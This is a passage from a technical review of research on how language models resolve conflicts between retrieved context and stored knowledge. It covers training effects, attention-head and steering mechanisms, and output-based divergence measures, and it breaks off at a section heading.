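The inequality shows that less stored knowledge can be enough for a model with a longer context window, but not that training will produce such a model.

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none of the tests contained a conflict. The decline may also partly reflect the test itself, because Uzunoglu and colleagues found evidence that the best window depends on how long the test questions are.

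Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to the question of conflict and use larger models. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the exam's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents answered better when the test documents supported the correct option, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong option.

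In a further experiment on the smaller Qwen3 models, the researchers trained only part of the network. When they trained only the feed-forward blocks, the models did better without documents and were harder to mislead. When they trained only the attention heads, the models did better with supporting documents but were easier to mislead.

### Does instruction tuning increase reliance on context?

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of instruction tuning on real models. They trained Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on Tulu, a public collection of instructions and responses, and repeated the conflict test on capitals. Before tuning, Pythia gave the capital it had learned in 87% of conflicts and the one in the context in 5%. After tuning, it gave the learned capital in 18% and the one in the context in 78%. For OLMo, the share of learned answers fell from 55% to 21%, and the share of answers from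 the context rose from 39% to 72%. Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction data typically encourages models to follow the text they receive.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite. They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three instruction collections, including Tulu, and tested them every 50 steps instead of only at the start and end. The tests included altered biographies of real people, passages about fictional world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word. On these conflicts, Llama2-7B's context-following rate rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning on Tulu, then fell to around 35%. Its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the fall began. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the fall.

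Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the context is redundant. Suppose an example contains the sentence "Emmy loved playing violin in free time" and asks which instrument Emmy played. The model has no stored knowledge of Emmy, so it needs the context. If the example is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from its weights. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, so these change its weights the most and teach it to use the context. Once it handles them well, more of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's. Relying on stored knowledge reduces that error further, and the model starts to do the same on other questions.

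Three filtering experiments on Alpaca, another instruction collection, support this explanation:

- Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that named countries or capitals and then tested the model on capitals. The fall remained, so the model was not just learning those particular facts.
- They kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the collection. The fall remained, so a shortage of contexts was not the cause either.
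- They removed the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context. The fall almost disappeared.

They also proved that a rise and fall can occur in a very simple model with one layer and one attention head. The proof follows the probability of the context's answer relative to that of the stored one:

M = P(context answer) / [P(context answer) + P(stored answer)]

If the training data contain at least as many examples that need the context as redundant ones, then for a suitable learning rate M rises in the first update and falls in the second. The proof assumes that training changes only the model's attention, and makes other simplifying assumptions. It also doesn't compare M after the second update with its starting value, so it doesn't show whether tuning increases reliance on context overall.

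Both findings can hold because Kim and colleagues compared the start of tuning with the end, while Goyal and colleagues also measured what happened in between. Llama2-7B followed the context less often by the end of tuning than at its peak, but still slightly more often than before tuning. Pythia and OLMo might also have peaked during tuning, before Kim and colleagues took their second measurement.

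The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile. Both groups tuned Pythia-6.9B on Tulu and tested it on capitals. Kim and colleagues saw the context-following rate rise from 5% to 78%, whereas Goyal and colleagues plot rates that stay between roughly 25% and 60%. The test texts also differed. Goyal and colleagues wrote short historical passages in which the capital had changed. Running the same test at every stage of tuning would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

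If redundant examples cause the fall, adding examples that contradict the model's knowledge should counteract it. Goyal and colleagues tried this with altered question-and-answer passages amounting to 10% of Alpaca. The model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the famous sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test, fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless adds contradicting examples when training a model for RAG, to counter the effect that Goyal and colleagues describe. Such training can also damage the model's stored knowledge, which often happened when Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) used simple fine-tuning on questions with counterfactual premises in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*

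### Examples with and without context

Instruction-tuning datasets usually mix examples with and without a context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, separated the two. They tuned two versions of each of three base models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same 29,000 examples. For one version, they inserted relevant passages into the responses, before the sentences those passages supported.

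The versions trained with passages scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average across 11 tests that supplied a context. The gain was larger on a test with contexts that contradict the facts:

| Base model | Tuned without passages | Tuned with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The versions trained with passages did worse when given no context. To investigate this, Lee and colleagues tuned further versions on false facts. Those trained with passages memorised the false facts less strongly than those trained without, but also forgot fewer of the true ones. Their weaker closed-book answers may therefore come partly from learning less during tuning, not only from losing what they knew before.

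The balance also depends on which tokens the model is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues trained their models to predict the responses but not the inserted passages. An earlier version of the work, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports that models trained to predict both relied more on their own knowledge. Learning to predict a passage stores its content in the weights, so the model needs the passage less when it responds.

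This study compares two tuned models, so it can't show whether either followed the context more than the base model did. But its result fits the analysis by Goyal and colleagues, who also proved that adding examples of pure recall draws attention away from the context. Lee and colleagues got the best balance in a single model from a roughly equal mix of the two kinds of example. They did better still with two separate models and a simple rule that chose between them based on whether the question came with a context.

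### The effect of the chat format

Some of the apparent effect of instruction tuning comes from the format of the prompt. A chat template adds markers to a conversation that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested base and tuned versions of eight open models on finding a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Most tuned models made more errors than their base versions. Removing the template reduced the tuned models' errors, in some cases below those of the base version.

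The differences were often small. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the target words with the template and 95.8% without it. With the template, the tuned models gave less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. When Wang, Bai and colleagues increased the attention to the user's text, the same model's score rose to 93.8%, but its score on a test that combines reading with arithmetic fell slightly. The shift in attention therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

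The hidden sentence about a sandwich in the park doesn't contradict anything in the weights, so this experiment didn't test conflict. But it shows a problem with studies that compare a base model on plain text with a tuned model in a chat template, because both the tuning and the format change. Goyal and colleagues applied the same template at every stage of tuning, so a change of format can't explain the rise and fall they observed.

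Comparisons across more model families show that instruction tuning doesn't always shift the balance in the same direction. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models one-sentence contradictions about capitals, authors, athletes and other subjects. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models gave their stored answers 12.7 percentage points less often than their base versions, while Mistral's instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave theirs 20.9 points more often, and 41.4 points more often on capitals alone. Instruction tuning covers many datasets and procedures, which can have opposite effects on how models handle conflicts.

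### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and compares every score R with the others in the group:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the context is wrong, a model that nearly always follows the document rarely produces the correct answer from its own knowledge, and training can't reward an answer that the model never produces.

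*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a reinforcement learning variant in which the model answers both with and without the document. The method treats both sets of answers as possible replies to the prompt that includes the document, and compares their scores. A correct closed-book answer can thus be rewarded as a response to a misleading document. The method also shrinks the penalty when a closed-book answer scores badly, multiplying negative advantages by a factor that can be as low as 0.01. Otherwise, the model would learn to abandon its own answers, because many of the training documents are helpful.

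The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Half of the documents in training were wrong.

| Method | Correct documents | Wrong documents | Wrong documents, only questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 65.7% | 13.5% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with documents | 77.6% | 26.9% | 57.6% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% | 89.6% |

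Ordinary GRPO made the model harder to mislead, and Knowledgeable-R1 improved on it considerably but lost 2.5 points when the documents were correct. On one-step questions with wrong documents, its advantage over ordinary GRPO shrank to 3.4 points (29.4% versus 26.0%), and both did worse than the untrained model with no document, which scored 32.3%. The wrong documents in training and testing came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognize how that benchmark alters its texts.

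Reinforcement learning can also change a model's closed-book answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that, after reinforcement learning, two Qwen3 models were better at recalling facts they previously could not retrieve, even though the training had not covered those facts. Instruction-tuned models closed much of their gap with reasoning models when the prompt told them to work through a hierarchy of categories first, which suggests that the facts were already in their weights. The study did not test conflicts, but if a model starts to recall a fact that it previously could not, a document that used to supply the missing answer can now contradict the model's own.

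In the comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues, the reasoning versions of Ministral-3 gave stored answers 5.0 points less often than the base versions, while the instruction-tuned versions gave them much more often. Reasoning models therefore do not necessarily keep their own answers more often. The effect seems to depend a lot on what the training rewards.

### Do larger models rely more on their own knowledge?

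The Pythia family suits this question because every size was pretrained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection. Kim and colleagues compared sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In conflicts, models of every size tended to follow the context early in pretraining and did so less later. By the end, the larger models were more likely to give their own answers. A 2023 study of smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 by Yu and colleagues had already suggested a similar pattern.

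Fouilhé and colleagues checked that earlier study using 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 such prompts for capitals alone. Across all six subjects, larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of stored answers.

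Part of this correlation reflects how many of the answers the models have learned, not which source they follow. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no answer of their own for the context to contradict. Counting these cases as conflicts makes small models look more likely to follow the context. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.81 for authors, athletes' sports, and companies' founders and headquarters, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. Those last two were the only subjects on which models above about 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of questions correctly without a context. The effect of size is weakest where most models have learned the answers, which suggests that much of it comes from larger models having learned more of them.

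When training is held fixed, larger base models from the same family still tend to keep their own answers more often when a short statement contradicts them. The trend varies in strength by family and is strongest in Qwen3. To measure it properly, researchers would have to test each model only on facts it can state without the context, as the better conflict experiments do.

Other factors matter much more than model size. For Qwen3-14B, changing the question from the standard form to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often the model gave its stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points.) In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the context-following rate from 29% to 93%, while a similar paragraph lowered it by up to 38.8 points in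 some Ministral models. Only a coherent passage supporting the false claim shifted all 31 models in the same direction, making the context's answer more likely.

The trend also does not extend to the largest models in use. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 are far larger than any of these 31 models, yet in Jeripity Venkata's tests both usually followed a single contradicting sentence, even about well-known subjects. Pythia-6.9B, without instruction tuning, followed the context in only 5% of its conflicts about capitals. The questions differed, but the larger models followed the context so much more often, contrary to the trend, that later training is a more likely explanation than size.

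## What happens inside the network when the two sources disagree?

A model's size and training affect how often it follows the context, but its answer to any single prompt depends on what the layers add to the hidden state at the position where the answer will appear. The shortest version of the Canberra example is the prompt "The capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" Researchers can measure which parts of the network make Sydney more probable and which make Canberra more probable. They can also weaken or strengthen a part and see whether the answer changes, which is better evidence than measurement alone that the part matters.

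### How the layers add up to an answer

Because every layer only adds to the hidden state, a word's final score is, apart from a normalisation step, a sum of contributions:

score(w) = u_w · x₀ + Σₗ (u_w · aₗ + u_w · mₗ)

Here u_w is the final matrix's vector for word w, x₀ is the hidden state before the first layer, and aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the feed-forward block add in layer l. The difference between two scores fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

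P(Sydney) / P(Canberra) = exp[score(Sydney) − score(Canberra)]

Suppose the attention heads that copy from the context raise Sydney's logit by 3 relative to Canberra's, and the rest of the network raises Canberra's by 2 relative to Sydney's. Sydney's logit ends up 1 higher, which makes Sydney about 2.7 times as probable as Canberra. In principle, the network needs no separate component to compare the sources, because adding their contributions can determine which answer is more probable.

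Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts of this form about world capitals to trace where the contributions come from. They switched off parts of two early open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. The results suggest three stages:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks enrich each word's hidden state, so the one for "Australia" comes to contain information about the country.
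2. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position, first the relation ("the capital of") and then the subject ("Australia").
3. In the middle and late layers, other heads bring in the candidate answers. Sydney comes from the word itself in the context, and Canberra comes from the hidden state of "Australia".

A false sentence in the prompt, such as one giving Sydney as Australia's capital, turned out to be an important source of the true answer, because it contains one of the prompt's two mentions of the country. When GPT-2 XL was about to give the real capital, blocking attention to the false city made the real capital more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made the real capital less probable.

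Jin and colleagues then added a second sentence that gave the correct capital. GPT-2 XL chose the correct capital 97.6% of the time, but now it copied the name from that sentence instead of recalling it. So an answer that matches the closed-book answer does not necessarily come from the weights.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) made an early attempt to find the responsible attention heads. They tested Pythia-1.4b on 62,992 prompts that paired countries with wrong capitals, and calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added to the real capital's score and to the false one's. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the real capital.

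Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 reverses its contribution as well as shrinking it. This cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4% and raised the share of answers based on the context from 26% to 86%. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50%, perhaps because feed-forward blocks also store the facts.

The attention head that Yu and colleagues found matters for capitals but is not a general switch between memory and context. Its weights mostly promoted geographical words, and on CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the same intervention made both memorised and context answers less common.

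The same study distinguished two types of head. A memory head, such as the one in layer 15, raises the score of the stored answer. A context head, which Yu and colleagues called an in-context head, raises the score of the answer in the context. Jin and colleagues looked for both types in a wider range of models. They ranked the heads by replacing one head's output at a time with its output on a prompt that had a marker for an unknown word instead of the false city, and measuring how far the balance between the two answers moved.

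Jin and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-ranking heads to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using capitals also worked on other subjects, but less reliably. In GPT-2 XL, the share of stored answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They did not test how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

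In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found "memory heads" that favour the stored answer by suppressing the context's answer rather than by retrieving the fact. Their prompts took the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favoured Apple attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its score. In the Canberra example, heads like these would help Canberra win by lowering Sydney's score.

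When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated this work and found a flaw in the data. GPT-2 small gave the true answer without the false sentence on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so nearly half were not knowledge conflicts at all. The main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia held after they filtered the prompts, but the heads mattered much less in other settings:

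- **A newer model.** In Llama 3.1 8B, they tried switching off the strongest context head and, separately, strengthening the two strongest memory heads. True answers rose only from 15% to 22%.
- **Other subjects.** In GPT-2 small, strengthening the two heads made true answers the majority for cars, computers and telecoms, but not for any other subject. Many of the car and computer prompts used names such as "Honda Aviator", which contain the answer.
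- **A different prompt.** Turning the final sentence into a question raised GPT-2 small's true answers from 5% to 50% without any change to the network.

Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama spreads the work over more attention heads or whether their measurement missed the important ones. Their measurement applied the model's final matrix to intermediate results, which can be misleading, especially in early layers.

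### Heads that carry both kinds of information

If each attention head had a fixed role, removing it would always move the answer in the same direction. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this in a small Gemma model from Google, using false context about capitals that was either a single sentence or a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer.

They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the context was a single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. For one head, removal raised the probability by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second. (The paper calls these context heads, although by the definition of Jin and colleagues a head whose removal helps the context is a memory head.)

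Removing several heads at once also gave uneven results. With the false paragraph in its context, the unchanged model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing any one of them alone had helped.

Li, Chen and Tong call this superposition: one head contributes to both the stored answer and the context's answer, in proportions that depend on its input. They show how it can arise in a toy network with two layers and one head in each. The network has to learn facts, and also to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The second head can do both jobs. It attends to the word to be copied with strength C₁ and to the subject of the fact with strength C₂, and writes the corresponding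 answers with strengths C₃ and C₄. When a prompt calls for both jobs, the network recalls the fact if:

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

One attention head can either copy a word from the context or recall a stored fact. To copy, it needs another head that marks each word with the word before it. Both heads therefore look like context heads when the model copies. If only the marking head is removed, the other can no longer copy and recalls the fact instead. Removing both destroys the recall that the intervention was supposed to protect.

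JuICE (Just Run Twice) avoids basing a change to one head on input that earlier changes have already altered. It first uses four examples to find heads that help in the desired direction for every kind of context, and keeps about five. It then runs the unmodified model on the prompt and saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads, with a positive scale to strengthen a head and a negative one to counteract it.

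The table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over six subjects. The researchers selected the heads for JuICE using capitals alone.

| Model | Method | No false context | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Unchanged | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma | JuICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
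| Gemma | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

The unchanged models almost never gave the true answer after a false paragraph, but JuICE recovered it in most cases. The stored fact was still available even when the model didn't give it as the answer. The second run made the largest difference in Gemma. For a single false sentence in Llama 2, removing heads worked about as well.

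JuICE can also push a model towards the context. Across five tests, this raised Llama 3 8B's average context-following rate from 43.4% to 66.8%, though only from 18.5% to 35.3% on the name-swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues introduced. In both uses, the operator has to choose the direction beforehand. JuICE does not detect conflicts or work out which source to trust.

### A direction that controls the choice

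The heads mostly deliver particular answers, so they could be the wrong place to look for a general switch. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked instead for a part of the hidden state that represents which source to use. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts with the same false context and the same question. Each pair had one prompt with an instruction to ignore the context and one with an instruction to use only the context.

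They then ran both prompts and replaced attention outputs from one run with those from the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. Yet the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that the middle layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

To isolate this setting, Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction in the hidden state after layer 16. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replace whatever the hidden state h contains along u with a fixed amount c:

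h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

They removed the instruction from the prompt and set c to 6 to make the model follow the context, or to −6 to make it follow its own knowledge. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the context's answer under the first setting and its own answer under the second. The fine-tuned model got 83% right, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

The same direction reached 73% in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without any training on this task. In the base model, before instruction tuning, it scored 0% without examples but did very well with ten worked examples in the prompt. It was fairly ineffective in a base model given the same fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B and found a similar direction in each. Each direction transferred to other versions of its own model, which suggests that the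 three model families share a similar mechanism, but not that one direction works in all models.

Every prompt in this experiment contained a conflict, and the paired prompts differed only in the instruction, so the direction represents which source to use, not whether the sources disagree. Minder and colleagues also found that model versions that performed better on this task separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction (a correlation of 0.908). Because this correlation is across model versions, it doesn't show how well the value along u predicts a model's choice on an individual prompt with no instruction.

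### Steering with many small features

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) also edited the middle layers, but with many directions instead of one. Its method, SpARE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, whereas a single number in the hidden state usually mixes several.

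The researchers gave models contexts that contradicted their knowledge and split the cases by which source each answer matched. They kept the features whose activity told them most about that choice, then sorted them by whether they were more active in context answers or in memory answers. To push a model towards its own knowledge, SpARE calculates how much of each context feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add:

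removed = min(z, z_C), added = max(z_M − z, 0)

z is the feature's current activity, and z_C and z_M are its average activities when the model answers from context and from memory. SpARE sets each average to zero for features it doesn't use for that source. The limits stop SpARE from removing more of a feature than is present or adding more than is typical. SpARE then converts both amounts back into vectors and adjusts the hidden state by their difference, multiplied by a chosen strength.

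In Gemma-2 9B, the method used fewer than 0.05% of the features in the layers it edited. Across Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, it steered the choice about 10% more accurately than earlier ways of editing hidden states. The most effective layers in Llama 3 were 13 to 16, close to where Minder and colleagues found their direction in Llama 3.1.

The selected features are probably not a complete account of the mechanism, because a feature that helps to steer a model may be one of several that have the same effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the top-ranked features is suboptimal across several text-generation tasks, because it misses similar features that rank lower. Adding those features improved the steering.

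### Damping the feed-forward blocks

This account has focused on attention so far, partly because many of the experiments tested attention heads. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead measured activity in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 8B Instruct, as the share of units in each block with a positive activation. A group of blocks in the middle and deeper layers was more active when the model's answer contradicted an accurate document than when it agreed with one.

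This difference is hard to interpret by itself. The labels came from comparing closed-book answers with accurate documents, so any answer that contradicted its document was also wrong. Extra activity could therefore reflect a harder question, a wrong answer, or reliance on stored knowledge. The intervention is stronger evidence, because Huang and colleagues set the output of eight of these blocks to zero and then fine-tuned the model to prefer the document. The table gives averages over six question sets, in which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong.

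| Version | Gives the document's answer | Gives the model's stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Damping only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Damping feed-forward blocks worked without fine-tuning, but added little when combined with it. When Huang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning but damped attention instead, the results were only slightly worse, at 68.4% and 6.8%. Damping ten or more feed-forward blocks sharply reduced the model's use of the document. The blocks therefore help stored answers compete with the document, but they also affect how the model reads, so a system can't switch them off as if they were a separate store.

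### Conflict within the weights

A model can also hold two incompatible answers in its weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created this situation by training four models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For half of these people, the training text contained two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. A second copy of each model was trained on only one version of each biography.

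The researchers estimated each layer's prediction and measured its entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell steadily for both copies until layer 40 of 48. After that, it fell further for the consistent copy but rose for the conflicted copy as a second answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same late divergence.

JuICE switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases for the fictional people, but in only 48% to 78% for real facts from DynamicQA. Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that were important in at least half of all conflicts, and found between 5 and 27 per model. Replacing those heads' outputs with the ones from the consistent copy switched at most 51.5% of answers about fictional people and 29.3% of answers about real facts. This suggests that competing facts mostly have their own routes to the output,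 though the search was too coarse to rule out a shared conflict mechanism.

### What an internal detector could measure

These mechanisms would give a detector different signals. Late uncertainty between two answers shows that they are competing, but a model may also be uncertain because it knows little about the subject. If the model confidently adopts Sydney, uncertainty can be low despite the conflict. The value along the direction found by Minder and colleagues might predict which source the model will follow, but it could be just as high for an accurate article that the user has told the model to rely on.

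A conflict detector needs a signal that differs between an article that names Sydney as Australia's capital and one that names Canberra, when the question is the same. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues used probes to find such a signal in the middle layers, separately from the features they used for steering. This signal would not show which source is correct.

The activity of a single context head is a poor candidate for that signal. A head that copies the capital from an article can copy Canberra as well as Sydney, so it may be just as active when there is no conflict. Yu and colleagues could interpret their head's output because they knew both candidate answers and compared its effect on the two scores. A deployed system usually doesn't have both answers. If it generated a closed-book answer, it could check that answer against the document directly, without reading the head.

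A threshold set on one head would also be unlikely to work on other prompts. The head's effect can reverse when a false sentence is expanded into a false paragraph, and the important heads differ between subjects and between models. An attacker who writes the document controls some of these conditions, such as the length of the false text. A probe that reads the whole hidden state depends less on any one head or feed-forward block because it can combine the contributions of many. It still has to be tested on kinds of conflict absent from its training data.

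## Can a conflict be measured from the model's outputs alone?

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which companies that run commercial models rarely share, but outputs are easier to get. The basic method asks the model a question twice, with and without the document, and compares the probabilities of the answers. A large difference shows that the document changed the answer. This doesn't reliably measure conflict, because a document can change the answer without contradicting what the model knows, and the model can keep its answer despite a contradiction.

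### Comparing two sets of probabilities

Suppose a model gives these probabilities when asked for the capital of Australia, without and with the article that names Sydney:

| Answer | Without the article (P) | With the article (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.515 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.465 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution lies from their average, then takes the mean of the two results:

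JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with KL(P, M) = Σₐ P(a) × log₂ [P(a) / M(a)]

The third answer contributes nothing because its probability doesn't change. The other two give:

KL(P, M) = 0.90 × log₂(0.90 / 0.515) + 0.08 × log₂(0.08 / 0.465) ≈ 0.725 − 0.203 = 0.522

KL(Q, M) = 0.13 × log₂(0.13 / 0.515) + 0.85 × log₂(0.85 / 0.465) ≈ −0.258 + 0.740 = 0.482

The divergence is the mean of 0.522 and 0.482, or about 0.50 bits. It can range from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no answer in common.

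Now suppose the article barely changes the model's answer, with Canberra at 0.88 and Sydney at 0.10. The divergence falls to about 0.001 bits, although the article contradicts the model as much as before. An accurate article that raised Canberra to 0.98 and left 0.01 each for Sydney and everything else would score about 0.025 bits, more than twenty times as much. Divergence measures how much the document changes the answer, so it misses contradictions that have little effect on it.

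The divergence can also be high when there is no conflict. If a model does not know which of four towns is the right answer, it might give each a probability of 0.25. A document that names one of them might raise that town to 0.97 and leave 0.01 for each of the others. The divergence is then about 0.46 bits, almost as high as in the Sydney case, but the model had no answer for the document to contradict. A system could avoid this error by first checking that the model has a clear closed-book answer, but that check would not reveal contradictions where the model keeps its closed-book answer despite the document.

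Real measurements show a similar overlap. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, compared two sets of passages using Llama 3 70B. One set contained the name-swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues introduced. For the other, they inserted the model's own answer into each passage so that it agreed with the model. The highest divergence at any token averaged 0.45 for the contradicting passages and 0.28 for the agreeing ones. The contradicting passages scored higher, as expected, but 0.28 is far from zero, perhaps partly because a passage can change the wording of an answer as well as its content. The false positive rate can't be calculated from these two averages because it depends on how widely the individual scores vary.

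### Persuasion and susceptibility

Some documents change answers more than others, and some answers are easier to change. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a separate score for each. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers with that context and the baseline answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, or about 1.44 bits. The article about Sydney scores about 1.76 nats when the baseline is the run without a document. Unlike Jensen–Shannon divergence, the score has no fixed upper limit, and it becomes very large when a context makes a previously improbable answer likely.

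The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H is entropy, so susceptibility is how much knowing the context reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. The second equality holds only if the baseline p(a | q) is an average over the contexts instead of the result of a single run without context, which is how the formal definition derives it. The score therefore depends on which contexts the researchers choose.

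Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models on 122 topics, such as official languages. For each topic, they used 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. A third of the contexts made a plain statement, a third added a word such as "definitely", and a third denied the statement. Their results for Pythia-6.9B show how closely the scores follow the model's behaviour:

- Contexts that changed the answer to their own scored significantly higher than contexts that left it unchanged on 59% of topics with open questions, but on only 34% with yes-or-no questions.
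- Denials scored differently from plain statements on most topics, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A high score therefore doesn't show what the context asserted.
- Real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.23.

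The last result is consistent with the effect of popularity on how often models follow the context. A susceptibility score could therefore help predict which source a model will follow on a given question. It can't show whether a particular document conflicts with what the model knows, because it averages over many documents.

Neither score accounts for the direction in which the answer moves. An article that moves the model from Canberra to Sydney gets the same persuasion score as one that moves it equally far towards Melbourne. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced the targeted persuasion score, which measures movement towards a chosen answer. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. To use it on an article,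 a system would first have to work out which answer the article supports.

### Using the difference to correct the answer

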